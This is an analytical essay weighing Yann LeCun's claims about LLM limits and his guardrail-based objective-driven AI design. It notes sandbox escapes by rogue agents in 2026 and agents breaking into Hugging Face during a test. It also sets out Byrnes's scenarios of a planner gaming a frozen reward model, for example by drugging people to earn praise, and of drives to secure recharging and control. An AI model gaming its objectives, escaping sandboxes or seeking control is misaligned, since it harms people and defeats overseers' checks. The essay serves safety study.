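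The falling failure rate that looked bad for LeCun may be an illusion. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. If an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half the tasks and 320 minutes on the others, it succeeds on 45% of 80-minute tasks and 36% of 160-minute tasks. With a single constant failure rate, the 45% would have dropped to 20%. The failure rate seems to fall only because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at 80 minutes, so most of its remaining successes are on easy ones.

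Zhao's remedy is to look at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed exactly as often as a single run of a two-hour task. In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which this comparison gave clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five most capable models in METR's first data release, it pointed to a rising one. The result depends on several assumptions that the data can't verify, and in the second release it disappears for the leading models if one keeps only tasks that METR timed with actual people. It may also just mean that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. (Zhao discloses that AI assistants, mainly Claude, carried out much of the mathematical derivation, which he then checked. LeCun's first argument would not lead one to expect that.)

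*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports an accelerating failure rate, and that agents directing themselves can collapse within as few as 16 steps. It gives a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over eight steps. If reliability were 0.61 at every step in every case, the success rate would be 2%, so the projection presumably averages over very different cases, and Zhao's warning about mixtures also applies here.

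LeCun may well be right that current agents get less reliable as a task goes on. But the evidence doesn't support the word "doomed", since the length of the tasks they can do has kept growing.

### A fixed amount of work per token

LeCun's second argument is that an LLM spends about the same amount of computation on every token, whether the question is simple, hard or impossible to answer, while people take longer over harder problems. The amount is fixed because the model produces each token by passing the text through a set number of layers (he suggested 36 or 92 to Fridman). He borrowed psychologists' distinction between System 1, which is quick and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate, and argued that LLMs have only System 1. A strong chess player, for example, can beat a beginner almost without thinking, using System 1, but plays much better against an equal with time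 to consider the options, using System 2.

In July 2025 LeCun gave Nicholas Thompson the example of a yes-or-no question. According to Digital Watch, he said that an LLM can devote only a fixed amount of computation to the answer, which "doesn't make any sense" if the question needs thought. This is correct for a model that has to answer at once. When Sinha and colleagues asked models for a running total without written working, even very large ones couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers in one go.

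LeCun himself had pointed out the way around this. He told Fridman that the computation available for an answer is constant "or is proportional to number of token produced in the answer". A program that writes 5,000 tokens of working before it writes "yes" does about 5,000 times as much computation as one that answers immediately, and each new token can draw on the working so far.

Reasoning models use this gap. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Developers start with an ordinary LLM and have it write out long attempts at problems whose answers they can check. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the network so that the kinds of working that led to correct answers become more likely. The finished model still writes one token at a time, but it tends to write more on harder problems, and it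 often abandons one approach and tries another.

In Sinha and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3 answering directly couldn't complete even four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The arithmetic is simple, and the researchers note that a model could in theory do the task in parallel instead of step by step, so the test measures how long a model can keep working accurately more than how deeply it can reason.

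These models also create a problem for the error formula. If errors only accumulated, thousands of extra tokens would make the final answer worse. On hard problems they often make it better, either because later tokens repair earlier mistakes or because small steps are easier, which lowers the error rate per token. LeCun's two arguments had always been in tension, since writing more solves the problem described in the second but worsens the one described in the first.

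When Fridman asked whether LLMs could do something like reasoning, LeCun said they could, but "only in a very simple way". They generate many candidate answers and select the best, which he called "incredibly wasteful" because the whole network has to run for every candidate. He would instead search a space of abstract representations, starting from a list of numbers, z, that represents an answer. A second network would take the question and z and output a single score, close to zero for a good answer and higher for a bad one. LeCun calls this an energy-based model.

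Because the score changes smoothly as z changes, the system can calculate which small adjustment to each number would lower the score, make those adjustments and repeat. This is gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks, except that here it improves one answer and leaves the network unchanged. Harder questions can take more rounds. When the score is low enough, a simple decoder turns z into words. The method doesn't work directly on words because there is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog".

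The idea is attractive, and LeCun pointed out that developers already train something similar, the reward model that grades a chatbot's answers during training. But it is difficult to train a scoring network that gives low scores only to good answers. If it also gives low scores to some bad answers, a powerful search will find them, and the system will choose one.

The objection that searching through text is wasteful is also about how much computation it takes. If it takes a thousand times as much as searching through representations, LeCun's design should win in the end, but the wasteful method can still produce the answer in the meantime. And a trained reasoning model doesn't try every possible string, because training has steered it towards the kinds of working that tend to succeed.

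In March 2024 LeCun predicted that over the next few years many systems would plan their answers before giving them, but that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs. The first part came true within a year, if writing out intermediate steps counts as planning. The second has looked wrong so far, because the reasoning models that arrived were autoregressive LLMs with extra training. LeCun told Thompson in 2025 that thinking happens in your head and you don't have to write it down "unless you do mathematics", or perhaps write code, which are two of the subjects in which reasoning models have done best.

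### Results up to late 2026

Models built on word-by-word prediction have become able to complete much longer tasks, according to METR's measurements. METR estimates a model's 50% horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short for such models, so its measurements can no longer show how fast the best models are improving.

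A 50% horizon is also a generous standard. In METR's original study, the tasks that models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time. Ord adds that a computer could score every task and that the agents didn't have to deal with other agents or tight limits on resources. METR's researchers noticed that agents struggled in "messier" settings, where feedback was unclear or they had to look for the relevant information.

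Mathematics is a harder case for LeCun's argument, because it requires long chains of reasoning on problems that aren't in the training data. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard math problems. The news site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score on the collection's hardest tier had been about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected many faulty problems and reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43 between the two scores, but these changes could not account for most of the rise.

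ARC-AGI-3 tests novelty more directly. It places a system in small interactive environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them, but the best AI score at the test's release in March 2026 was 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave two results for Astra from the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model. The lower score is the one comparable with other models' scores. The gap suggests that memory was a weakness, as LeCun had claimed, and that engineers could compensate for much of it without replacing the LLM.

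Agents have done less well at actual research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". People had still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). These results are consistent with the view that AI systems execute long pieces of work well but choose badly when no one can check the answer for them, though two case studies and one company's figures can't establish it.

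In November, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported that a mathematician had used Claude's help to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took it as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that it was odd to call an AI superintelligent when it still can't drive.

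That reply is typical of how his case has shifted. In 2023 he told Ng, in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, that LLMs could only reproduce plans already stored in their memory. In 2026 he put much more weight on the physical world. In April he told an audience at Brown University that "AI sucks" and repeated that fluent language fools us, according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* recounts that at the VivaTech fair in Paris he conceded that LLMs were useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but still denied that they were a path to human-level intelligence. At another conference that summer, he called them "completely useless, essentially" for signals from video or industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

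LeCun's claim about human-level AI can still hold despite this evidence, because the physical gaps remain. His claim that LLMs "certainly can't plan" has held up less well, because a program that is superhuman at some coding must be doing something that counts as planning, even if it does so in text and with a great deal of computation.

### From "not human-level" to "not dangerous"

On 16 September 2026 LeCun spoke at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, shortly after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for the industry to slow down. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he questioned whether LLMs could even endanger humanity, arguing that their abilities are very limited and that they aren't a viable path to humanlike intelligence.

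The conclusion also depends on the premise that only a system with humanlike intelligence could be that dangerous. This premise has some support, because taking control from people who are trying to prevent it would be a very long task in a very messy setting, and agents do worst in those conditions. If the failure rate rises as a task goes on, a plan that takes months has little chance of succeeding.

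But a system can have the particular skills needed to do harm without having the rest. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, as METR reported the following month, although they lacked physical skills such as loading a dishwasher. An attacker also doesn't need to be reliable if it can keep trying. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 500 independent attempts give a 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%, chance of at least one success. This calculation applies LeCun's formula to failures instead of good answers, and makes the same strong assumption of independence. Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure would be lower. Defenders may also notice the first attempt and fix the vulnerability. Still, a system that makes too many errors to be useful for accounting may be able to carry out a harmful cyberattack.

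LeCun's timeline poses a further difficulty for the argument. He told Thompson in 2025 that human-level AI, built to a different design, might arrive within a decade, and that five years was the shortest time he could imagine for even being on a good path to it. If LLMs are a dead end, people who worry about superhuman machines are wrong about which design will produce them, and perhaps about when, but they can still worry about the system he is trying to build. LLMs that write good code may also help researchers build it sooner.

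Thompson asked LeCun whether his optimism came from believing that LLMs would never become all-powerful, and LeCun said that was correct. But the optimism he went on to describe was about how far machines would progress, which doesn't bear on safety. He bases his claim that such machines would be safe on how he proposes to design them.

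## How objective-driven AI is meant to be made safe

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, LeCun agreed with his opponents that "LLMs are not controllable." He proposes building a different kind of system, which he calls objective-driven AI. It would search for the actions that score best on a set of objectives and take those, and engineers would write guardrails, or rules against harm, into the objectives. The guardrails would apply to every plan the system considered, however unfamiliar, whereas an LLM learns to behave well from examples and may behave badly when a prompt is unlike any of them.

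### HAL's missing rule

LeCun already had the outline of this idea in 2019, when he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a case of value misalignment because it had an objective but no rule against killing people. He modelled his remedy on law. People would do some bad things if left to themselves, so we use laws and education to change their aims. A legal code lists forbidden acts and the penalties for them. LeCun sees it as an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes so that a system can look for the best one.

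A speeding fine does work like a penalty in a formula, and some drivers decide to pay it. But laws also depend on police, courts, and most people not wanting to kill anyone. A machine like the one LeCun describes would have only the motives that engineers gave it, so safety would depend much more on its rules.

Fridman then asked what LeCun would improve in a HAL 10,000. He said he wouldn't ask it to keep secrets and tell lies. LeCun thinks HAL breaks because of a conflict between the part of its memory that holds the real purpose of the mission and the part that doesn't. He also suggested building in a few rules that the machine has to follow, like the Hippocratic oath for doctors. He was not proposing the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which he thought impractical. Yet the two guardrails he offered Fridman in 2024 are close to Asimov's second and first laws.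 They were to obey humans, and not to obey them if it hurts other humans, "within limits". When Fridman said he had heard that somewhere before, LeCun replied, "maybe in a book".

In 2019 LeCun also said that rules sometimes have bad side effects, and that we need to be able to break them when they obviously shouldn't apply. If a machine can break a built-in rule in such cases, its safety depends on its judgement of what is obvious, but if it can't, it will follow the rule even when that causes harm. Three years later, he chose a fixed set of basic costs.

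### The parts and the planning loop

LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) set out the design. His employer had previewed it in February 2022 in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn* (2022). By July 2023, LeCun (2023) was presenting the same parts in slides under the name "Objective-Driven AI". By March 2024, safety had become part of his case for the design. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) promised systems that would learn, reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe".

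The design has six parts, or modules. Imagine a household robot that has to carry a kitchen knife to the sink while someone is in the room. A perception module turns the camera input, x, into a list of numbers that describes the relevant parts of the scene, s[0] = Enc(x). An actor proposes a sequence of movements, a[0], a[1] and so on. The world model, which LeCun hopes to train with JEPA, predicts what each movement would lead to:

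s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

A cost module then gives each predicted state a score, C(s[t]), which is higher for worse states, and adds up the scores to get a total for the plan. The actor changes the movements to lower the total, either by calculating which small adjustments would help or, when the choices are discrete, by trying alternatives. The robot carries out only the first movement or the first few, looks at the room again and makes a new plan. The other two modules are a short-term memory, which records states and their costs, and a configurator, which sets up the rest of the system for the task.

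Engineers call this model-predictive control, and LeCun told Fridman that they have planned rocket trajectories this way since the early 1960s. According to the paper, the main difference is that this system learns its world model and part of its cost function. Nobody can write down and check equations of motion for a person moving around a kitchen, as engineers can for a rocket, so the robot's safety would depend on a neural network's predictions. Planning again after each step should correct many errors, but it can't undo an injury the robot has already caused.

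The cost module has two parts, whose sum is C(s). One part, the intrinsic cost, measures how bad a state is in itself. Engineers write it and the system can't change it. The paper's examples are mostly drives such as pain, hunger and curiosity, but Meta AI's preview also mentions "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints", a category that would include guardrails. LeCun wants this part to stay fixed to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

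The second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs, because the planner can't simulate events indefinitely. It takes a state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, and adjusts itself to predict that cost more accurately. For example, a rule about injuries would give a low cost to a knife at the edge of a table, because it has hurt nobody yet, but a good critic would give it a high one. The memory also stores states that the system has only imagined, so a robot can learn that the knife's position is dangerous without injuring anyone, though what it learns then depends on how accurately it imagines the outcome.

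Two details of the paper weaken the guarantee that a fixed cost seems to offer. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate terms:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

The terms are fixed, but the configurator sets their weights, u, so that the system can focus on different goals at different times. If it gave a guardrail a weight of zero, the guardrail would remain in the system but have no effect. Engineers could set a minimum weight for guardrails. But LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the design and leaves open how it would choose subgoals.

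The system doesn't always plan, because planning is slow. The paper also lets it train a faster network to imitate the planner's results, much as an experienced driver stops thinking about the gears. In this reactive mode, the system chooses its action without using the world model or the cost. The guardrail influenced the plans that the network learned from, but it doesn't check the action itself. In a situation unlike those it trained on, the network might do something the planner would have rejected, which is the same reason LeCun objects to LLMs.

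### Penalties and prohibitions

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own plan. In a LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* (2025), he wrote that "the only actions they can take" should be towards objectives that we give them, subject to guardrails. The 2022 equations describe something weaker than the prohibition this wording suggests. They add costs together, so a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty.

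An invented example shows the difference. The robot can carry the knife straight past the person, which has a task cost of 0 but carries a penalty of 5 if it cuts them. Or it can wait until they move, which has a task cost of 3 and no penalty. Suppose it multiplies the penalty by the chance of harm that its world model predicts, which is a common way to handle uncertainty:

total cost = task cost + (chance of harm × penalty)

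| Penalty for harm | Predicted chance of harm | Total cost of going straight past | Total cost of waiting | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 3 | Wait |
| 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 3 | Go past |
| 50 | 10% | 5 | 3 | Wait |
| 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 3 | Go past |

With a penalty of 5 for harm and 3 for delay, the robot waits if harm is certain but goes past whenever the chance of harm is below 60%, because the expected penalty is then lower. Even when working as designed, it would therefore take a 10% chance of stabbing someone to avoid a short wait, which no sensible person would accept.

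Engineers can raise the penalty, but almost everything a robot does has some chance of hurting someone. With a penalty of 3 million, the robot would wait whenever that chance exceeded one in a million, and it might never get the knife to the sink. Engineers could also make it plan for the worst possible outcome instead of the average one, but that would create much the same problem.

With a hard constraint, the planner first rejects every plan whose predicted chance of harm is above a limit, say 1%, and then picks the best-scoring plan that remains. If the predicted chance is 10%, the robot can't go past the person, however long it has to wait. The constraint can therefore stop the system from trading someone's safety for speed. This is closer to what most people would expect a "guardrail" to do, and engineers could build it into LeCun's design. But a hard constraint can't correct a wrong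 prediction, so if the real chance of harm is 10% and the world model predicts 0.5%, the plan passes.

### How a guardrail can miss the harm

LeCun's LinkedIn post also gave examples of simple rules, which the news site The Decoder quoted. One was to avoid running people over. Another was "Don't swing your arm around when people are nearby", especially when holding a kitchen knife.

The second rule is sensible advice for a person, but engineers have to put it in measurable terms for a planner. They must decide how close "nearby" is and which movements count as swinging. Their definition has to cover dangerous movements that aren't ordinarily called swings, such as a slow, straight thrust with the knife, without preventing the robot from working in a busy kitchen.

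Even a perfect definition only works if the robot perceives the scene correctly. If a child is behind the open fridge door and the perception module doesn't detect her, the predicted states won't include her and the penalty will be zero. LeCun wants his systems to ignore details they can't predict, such as the motion of leaves beside a road, which saves a great deal of computation. But a toddler's next movement is also hard to predict, and the robot mustn't ignore it.

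The robot may also see the child but predict her movements wrongly, for example by expecting her to stay where she is when she is about to reach for the counter.

Search makes all these errors worse because the planner looks for the plan with the best overall score, and a dangerous shortcut scores very well if the system misses the danger. Suppose the system misses the danger of one dangerous shortcut in a million, and its errors are independent. If it evaluates 1,000 dangerous shortcuts, the chance that it rates at least one as safe is about 0.1%. If it evaluates a million with the same guardrail, the chance is 63%.

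LeCun's design does have an advantage in preventing ordinary accidents. A system that predicts the consequences of its actions can avoid some harms it has never caused before, and its predictions should improve as its world model does. This is part of what he means when he says that better AI will be safer. It is an empirical question whether the gaps in that model will close faster than the system's search for actions finds them.

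### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes works full time on how to give brain-like AI systems motives that people would be happy with, and he shares many of LeCun's assumptions about what such systems will look like. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argued that the safety of LeCun's proposed system depends on its intrinsic cost, and that LeCun's paper has only a few vague sentences about what that cost should contain.

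Byrnes thought some of those sentences described drives that would make AI less safe. A robot that avoids "hunger", meaning a low battery, has a reason to make sure it can recharge without anyone's permission. Pain and curiosity create similar reasons to seek control. This is instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to stay running and gain resources. Engineers could leave these drives out, but Byrnes replied that a system might need curiosity to learn at all, and that a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell leads to the same problem. He also didn't think treating the machines well would be enough. People who feel hunger and pain can be good colleagues because they also have kinder motives, which sociopaths lack even though they feel hunger and pain too.

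The paper does suggest kinder motives, such as enjoying human company and praise and finding people's pain unpleasant. It doesn't explain how to build them, so Byrnes acknowledged that he had to guess. In his version, people watch video from the robot and rate each frame from one to ten on questions such as whether anyone nearby feels joy or is praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost.

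Byrnes then imagined a robot that straps people to beds and gives them endless heroin, so that they thank it deliriously. The robot gets top scores for company, joy and praise. He didn't claim it would necessarily do exactly this, but he guessed that some failure of this kind was pretty likely, and he saw no strong reason to expect otherwise. In a milder example, a robot finds that films of happy people also score well, then edits the textures in a film to raise the score further. The scoring network is frozen, so it can't learn that these scores are mistaken. LeCun wanted a fixed cost function so that good rules wouldn't drift, but fixing it also preserves any errors in the rules.

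The critic has a similar weakness, because it has to score plans unlike anything in its memory, and the search favours plans that the critic scores too highly. One remedy is to penalise unfamiliar plans. Byrnes saw some promise in this, but thought the obvious versions would stop the system from learning new things or doing research.

A commenter pointed out that the intrinsic cost receives the system's internal description of the world rather than raw video, and the paper supports this reading. Byrnes agreed that this design might reduce one of his two problems, but it raises others. People would have to label lists of numbers that they can't interpret, and the meaning of those numbers may change as the rest of the system learns, while the intrinsic cost stays the same. A rule that responds to the numbers for "person" could stop working after an update to the perception module. Engineers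 could freeze the perception module as well, or check every guardrail after each update, but then they could no longer build a fixed cost once and rely on it.

In the same discussion, Byrnes mentioned an advantage of the design. Engineers would know which part was the world model and which was the critic, even if they couldn't interpret the numbers inside, so they could intervene in ways that depend on knowing what each part does.

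Byrnes's heroin example depends on his guess about how the ratings would work, and LeCun's simple rules of 2025 don't need a network that measures joy. A long list of such rules might work quite well for a robot with a narrow job, particularly if its motors are weak. Rules are harder to write for a system that can do more, because nobody can list every way to cause harm while running a company or designing a drug. For those systems, LeCun relies on the two guardrails he considers most important, submission to humans and empathy, which are the kind of motive Byrnes says no one knows how to write.

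Byrnes also anticipated the defence that everything in a vision paper is sketchy. He compared the paper to a plan to engineer a new intelligent species that left the question of whether the species would care about people until later. If researchers solved the other problems first, they might publish a way to build capable machines before anyone knew how to make those machines care about people. In 2019, LeCun had put off the question of objectives because nobody had a design for an autonomous intelligent machine. By 2022 he had published one, so by his own standard the question was no longer premature.

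### Who writes the rules, and who can remove them

LeCun wants communities with different values to have different AI systems. He told Fridman in 2024 that the systems could all share a minimum set of guardrails, "basic things that everybody would agree on", and that each community could then add its own. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that people agree on relatively few basic principles and that no system can seem unbiased to everyone.

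People could plausibly agree on a short list of rules, since almost everyone opposes running people over, but the rules would still need interpretation. "Obey humans" doesn't specify whom a machine should obey when its owner and a police officer give opposite orders. A rule against hurting people has to allow surgery, and someone has to decide what LeCun's phrase "within limits" covers. In 2019 he expected lawmakers and computer scientists to work this out together. Legislatures do settle such questions, but courts then spend years on cases that legislators didn't foresee, whereas a robot has to act in those cases immediately.

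LeCun also told Fridman that "we can put guardrails in open source systems", and that these would "guarantee" a minimum level of safety. He was talking about future systems built to his design, not Meta's Llama models. It is hard to see how the guarantee would work, because anyone can download a system with open weights and change it. The paper says the intrinsic cost must not be open to learning or to "external modifications", but a developer can prevent external modifications only while it controls the computer running the system. Someone with their own copy could remove a guardrail by setting its weight to zero in the paper's equation.

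Separating a guardrail from the rest of the system makes it easy to inspect, but may also make it easy to remove. Most users would probably leave the default rules alone, as most drivers leave their airbags connected. The rules would then prevent many accidents, but they wouldn't stop someone who wanted to cause harm. A developer could lock the guardrails into special hardware or run the system only on its own servers, but users would then lose some of the freedom that LeCun values in open systems. On deliberate misuse, he argues separately that defenders will have AI at least as good as the attackers'.

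### The comparison with turbojets

LeCun doesn't expect engineers to get the guardrails right the first time. He told Fridman in 2024 that there would be no single solution and no mathematical proof of safety. Systems would sometimes behave unexpectedly because a guardrail was wrong, and engineers would then correct the guardrail. He called it "ridiculous" to think that a slight mistake would kill us.

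His favourite analogy is the turbojet, which can run at very high temperatures for 20 hours and carry a two-engine airliner halfway around the world. He said that no one discovered a general principle of turbojet safety, and that it took decades to fine-tune the design. According to him, General Electric and Snecma, the French manufacturer now called Safran Aircraft Engines, didn't have separate groups for turbojet safety, because a better turbojet is also a safer one. He concluded that AI doesn't need specific safety provisions either.

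Jet engines became reliable through long experience, and it makes sense for an engine's designers to be responsible for its safety. But manufacturers can't decide on their own that a better engine is safe enough. An outside regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration, enforces specific safety requirements. Before it certifies an engine, its rules require a safety analysis showing that the most hazardous failures would occur no more than about once in ten million flight hours. The manufacturer must also show in a test that the engine can contain the damage if a fan blade breaks off at full speed. In April 2024, a month after LeCun's interview, the agency also issued a rule requiring certain aircraft and engine manufacturers to run a formal safety management system and name an executive accountable for it.

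LeCun may have come to accept part of this. According to Digital Watch, in July 2025 he compared AI to aeroplanes, which are safe because of careful engineering and regulation. The analogy is much stronger with regulation included, but it then supports outside testing of AI before release, which is one of his opponents' demands. It also has to account for the passengers who died while engineers were learning, as TIME's editors noted when he used it in 2023.

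An objective-driven system also differs technically from an engine because it searches for the plan that best meets its objective within its guardrails. A more capable version may therefore find a gap that the previous one missed. In the earlier calculation, a guardrail that almost always held against 1,000 dangerous shortcuts would probably fail against a million. New engines also run hotter than old ones, which is one reason that regulators certify each new type, but the extra heat isn't directed at the engine's weakest parts.

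LeCun can reply that engineers will test each generation and fix the faults they find before building the next. This may be enough if capabilities grow slowly and each failure is visible and does limited damage. His optimism about guardrails therefore depends heavily on his belief that AI will improve gradually.

LeCun applied the same reasoning to the rogue AI agents of 2026. Constantin's *'I think he's completely deluded'* (2026) reports that he blamed the incidents on leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test software. On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that the incidents had mainly exposed weak safeguards, and that better system architecture and safety engineering could control the risk, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). If the agents got out because a sandbox leaked, developers can repair it, which is how iteration should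 work. But a sandbox limits what a system can reach without changing what it tries to do, so a better sandbox would provide little evidence about whether guardrails inside the objective work.

### What has been built

The 2022 paper warned that making the complete design work would probably take many years. It left open whether a system could learn several levels of description from video, how the memory would operate and how the actor would find good plans. In 2024 LeCun told Fridman that there was still "zero demonstration" of a system that had taught itself to plan at several levels, though engineers could build two levels by hand. For a robot dog, for example, one program would plan a path to the kitchen and another would work out how to move the legs.

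This gap matters for safety as well as capability. "Go to the kitchen" looks harmless as an abstract plan, but the robot could cause harm in carrying it out, for example by where it puts its foot. Guardrails would have to work at every level of the plan, including levels the system had invented and engineers might not understand.

Meta's researchers tested a smaller part of the design in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a successor to the video system that LeCun had described to Fridman. They trained a version of it on about 62 hours of robot video, then used it to control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. Using the planning loop from the 2022 paper, the system picked up and moved objects by searching for actions whose predicted result came closest to a picture of the goal. Because the planner scored actions by their distance from the goal, the experiment didn't test whether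 a rule about harm would make it reject a quicker route.

LeCun now continues the work at his own company, AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 before shipping any commercial code, according to Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* (2026). The company said it would build "controllable and safe" systems, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* (2026), but LeCun gave no definite date for its first world model. The intended uses include robotics, health care and industrial process control, but LeCun said in June that "It's not going to happen next year", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026).

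LeCun defended guardrails to Fridman by appealing to the design and to the history of jet engines. Experiments could now supply better evidence. Researchers could place a dummy between a robot arm and its goal, make the route through the dummy the quickest one, and count how often the arm takes it. They could then hide part of the dummy, retrain the perception module, and let the planner consider a thousand times as many plans. If the collision rate stayed near zero throughout, LeCun would have good evidence that guardrails work for a robot arm, though not yet for a system that can write software or run a company.

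## The argument that AI will arrive gradually and will not want to take over

LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe by trial and error, which can work only if they have time to fix their mistakes and the machines don't resist being fixed. He thinks both conditions will hold. When Fridman asked him in 2024 why the people he calls "AI doomers" were wrong, his answer on the Lex Fridman Podcast rested on four premises:

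1. Superintelligence will not be "an event". Nobody is going to discover a secret, switch on a machine and lose control of the world.
2. Machines will be about as intelligent as a cat or a parrot before they are as intelligent as people, and engineers will learn to build guardrails along the way.
3. Intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Social species such as humans, baboons, chimpanzees and wolves have that wish because it is hardwired into them. Orangutans, which are not social, lack it, though they are almost as smart as we are.
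4. People have "all kinds of incentive" to make AI submissive, so they will build it that way.

He added that other people's AI would stop any system that went rogue, which is a separate argument about defence.

How fast machines improve hardly matters if they never work against people, but if some do, slow improvement gives people a chance to catch them while they are weak. For LeCun's opponents to be right, a system would therefore have to work against people without any wish to dominate them, and become good at it before anyone had learned to prevent it.

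### Cats first

LeCun argues for gradual progress mostly by listing abilities he says LLMs lack. Engineers have to get each one working and then make them work together, and he expects problems nobody has met yet.

That is a good reason to expect human-level AI to take a long time, but a weaker reason to expect it to arrive gradually. An aeroplane missing one wing can't fly until the wing is added. Similarly, if human-level AI needs five parts and engineers have four, adding the fifth might suddenly change what the system can do, even after decades of work.

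The idea of a cat stage also fits poorly with what LeCun had told Fridman a few minutes earlier, that no single number can measure intelligence because it is a collection of skills and an ability to learn new ones. Orangutans, he said, are smarter than people at surviving in a forest. If skills can come separately, as they do in current LLMs, engineers waiting for a system with cat-level intelligence could miss one that was dangerous in its own field.

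His hardware figures raise a similar doubt. He estimated that matching a human brain, which runs on 25 watts, would take 100,000 to a million AI chips, each drawing half a kilowatt to a kilowatt. He concluded that engineers must reduce power consumption before human-level AI can be everywhere. Fridman had earlier brought up Mark Zuckerberg's talk of 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which is within LeCun's range. On these rough numbers, a company that found the right design might already own enough chips to run it, so a chip shortage wouldn't necessarily delay the first human-level system.

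Fridman asked whether AI might have its own Manhattan Project, in which it mattered who got there first. LeCun said no, because breakthroughs spread. Other groups reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months without detailed information. He argued that once people know something is possible, they know it is worth trying, and that employees who change companies carry ideas with them.

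This is a strong argument against one laboratory keeping a long lead, but it has little bearing on how large a single advance can be. If a dangerous advance spreads in three months, many more groups have to learn to handle it safely within that time.

### How long he expects it to take

In March 2024 LeCun told Fridman that assembling all the parts would take "at least a decade and probably much more". He said that for the previous 12 or 15 years he had heard people say AGI was around the corner, and that they had always been wrong.

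By July 2025 he sounded a little more hopeful. In a conversation with Nicholas Thompson, he gave five years as the minimum for "at least being on a good path" to human-level AI, then added, "It could be 10, it could be more." He said it was probably more, because the work is almost always harder than people think. Digital Watch's summary of the conversation gives his forecast as human-level AI "within 5-10 years", which the transcript below it doesn't support.

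His dates also moved less than it seems. In the first interview he said human-level AI would take at least a decade, which meant 2034 at the earliest, and by the second he thought it might arrive within a decade, which meant by 2035.

Even that small change affects his claim that it is too early to worry. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (Leong, 2023) quotes him comparing work on superhuman AI alignment, the problem of giving such systems the right goals, with worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so if human-level AI might be ten years away, the equivalent date is about 1929. Frank Whittle applied for his turbojet patent in January 1930, so an engineer who asked about safety then would at least have had a design to examine.

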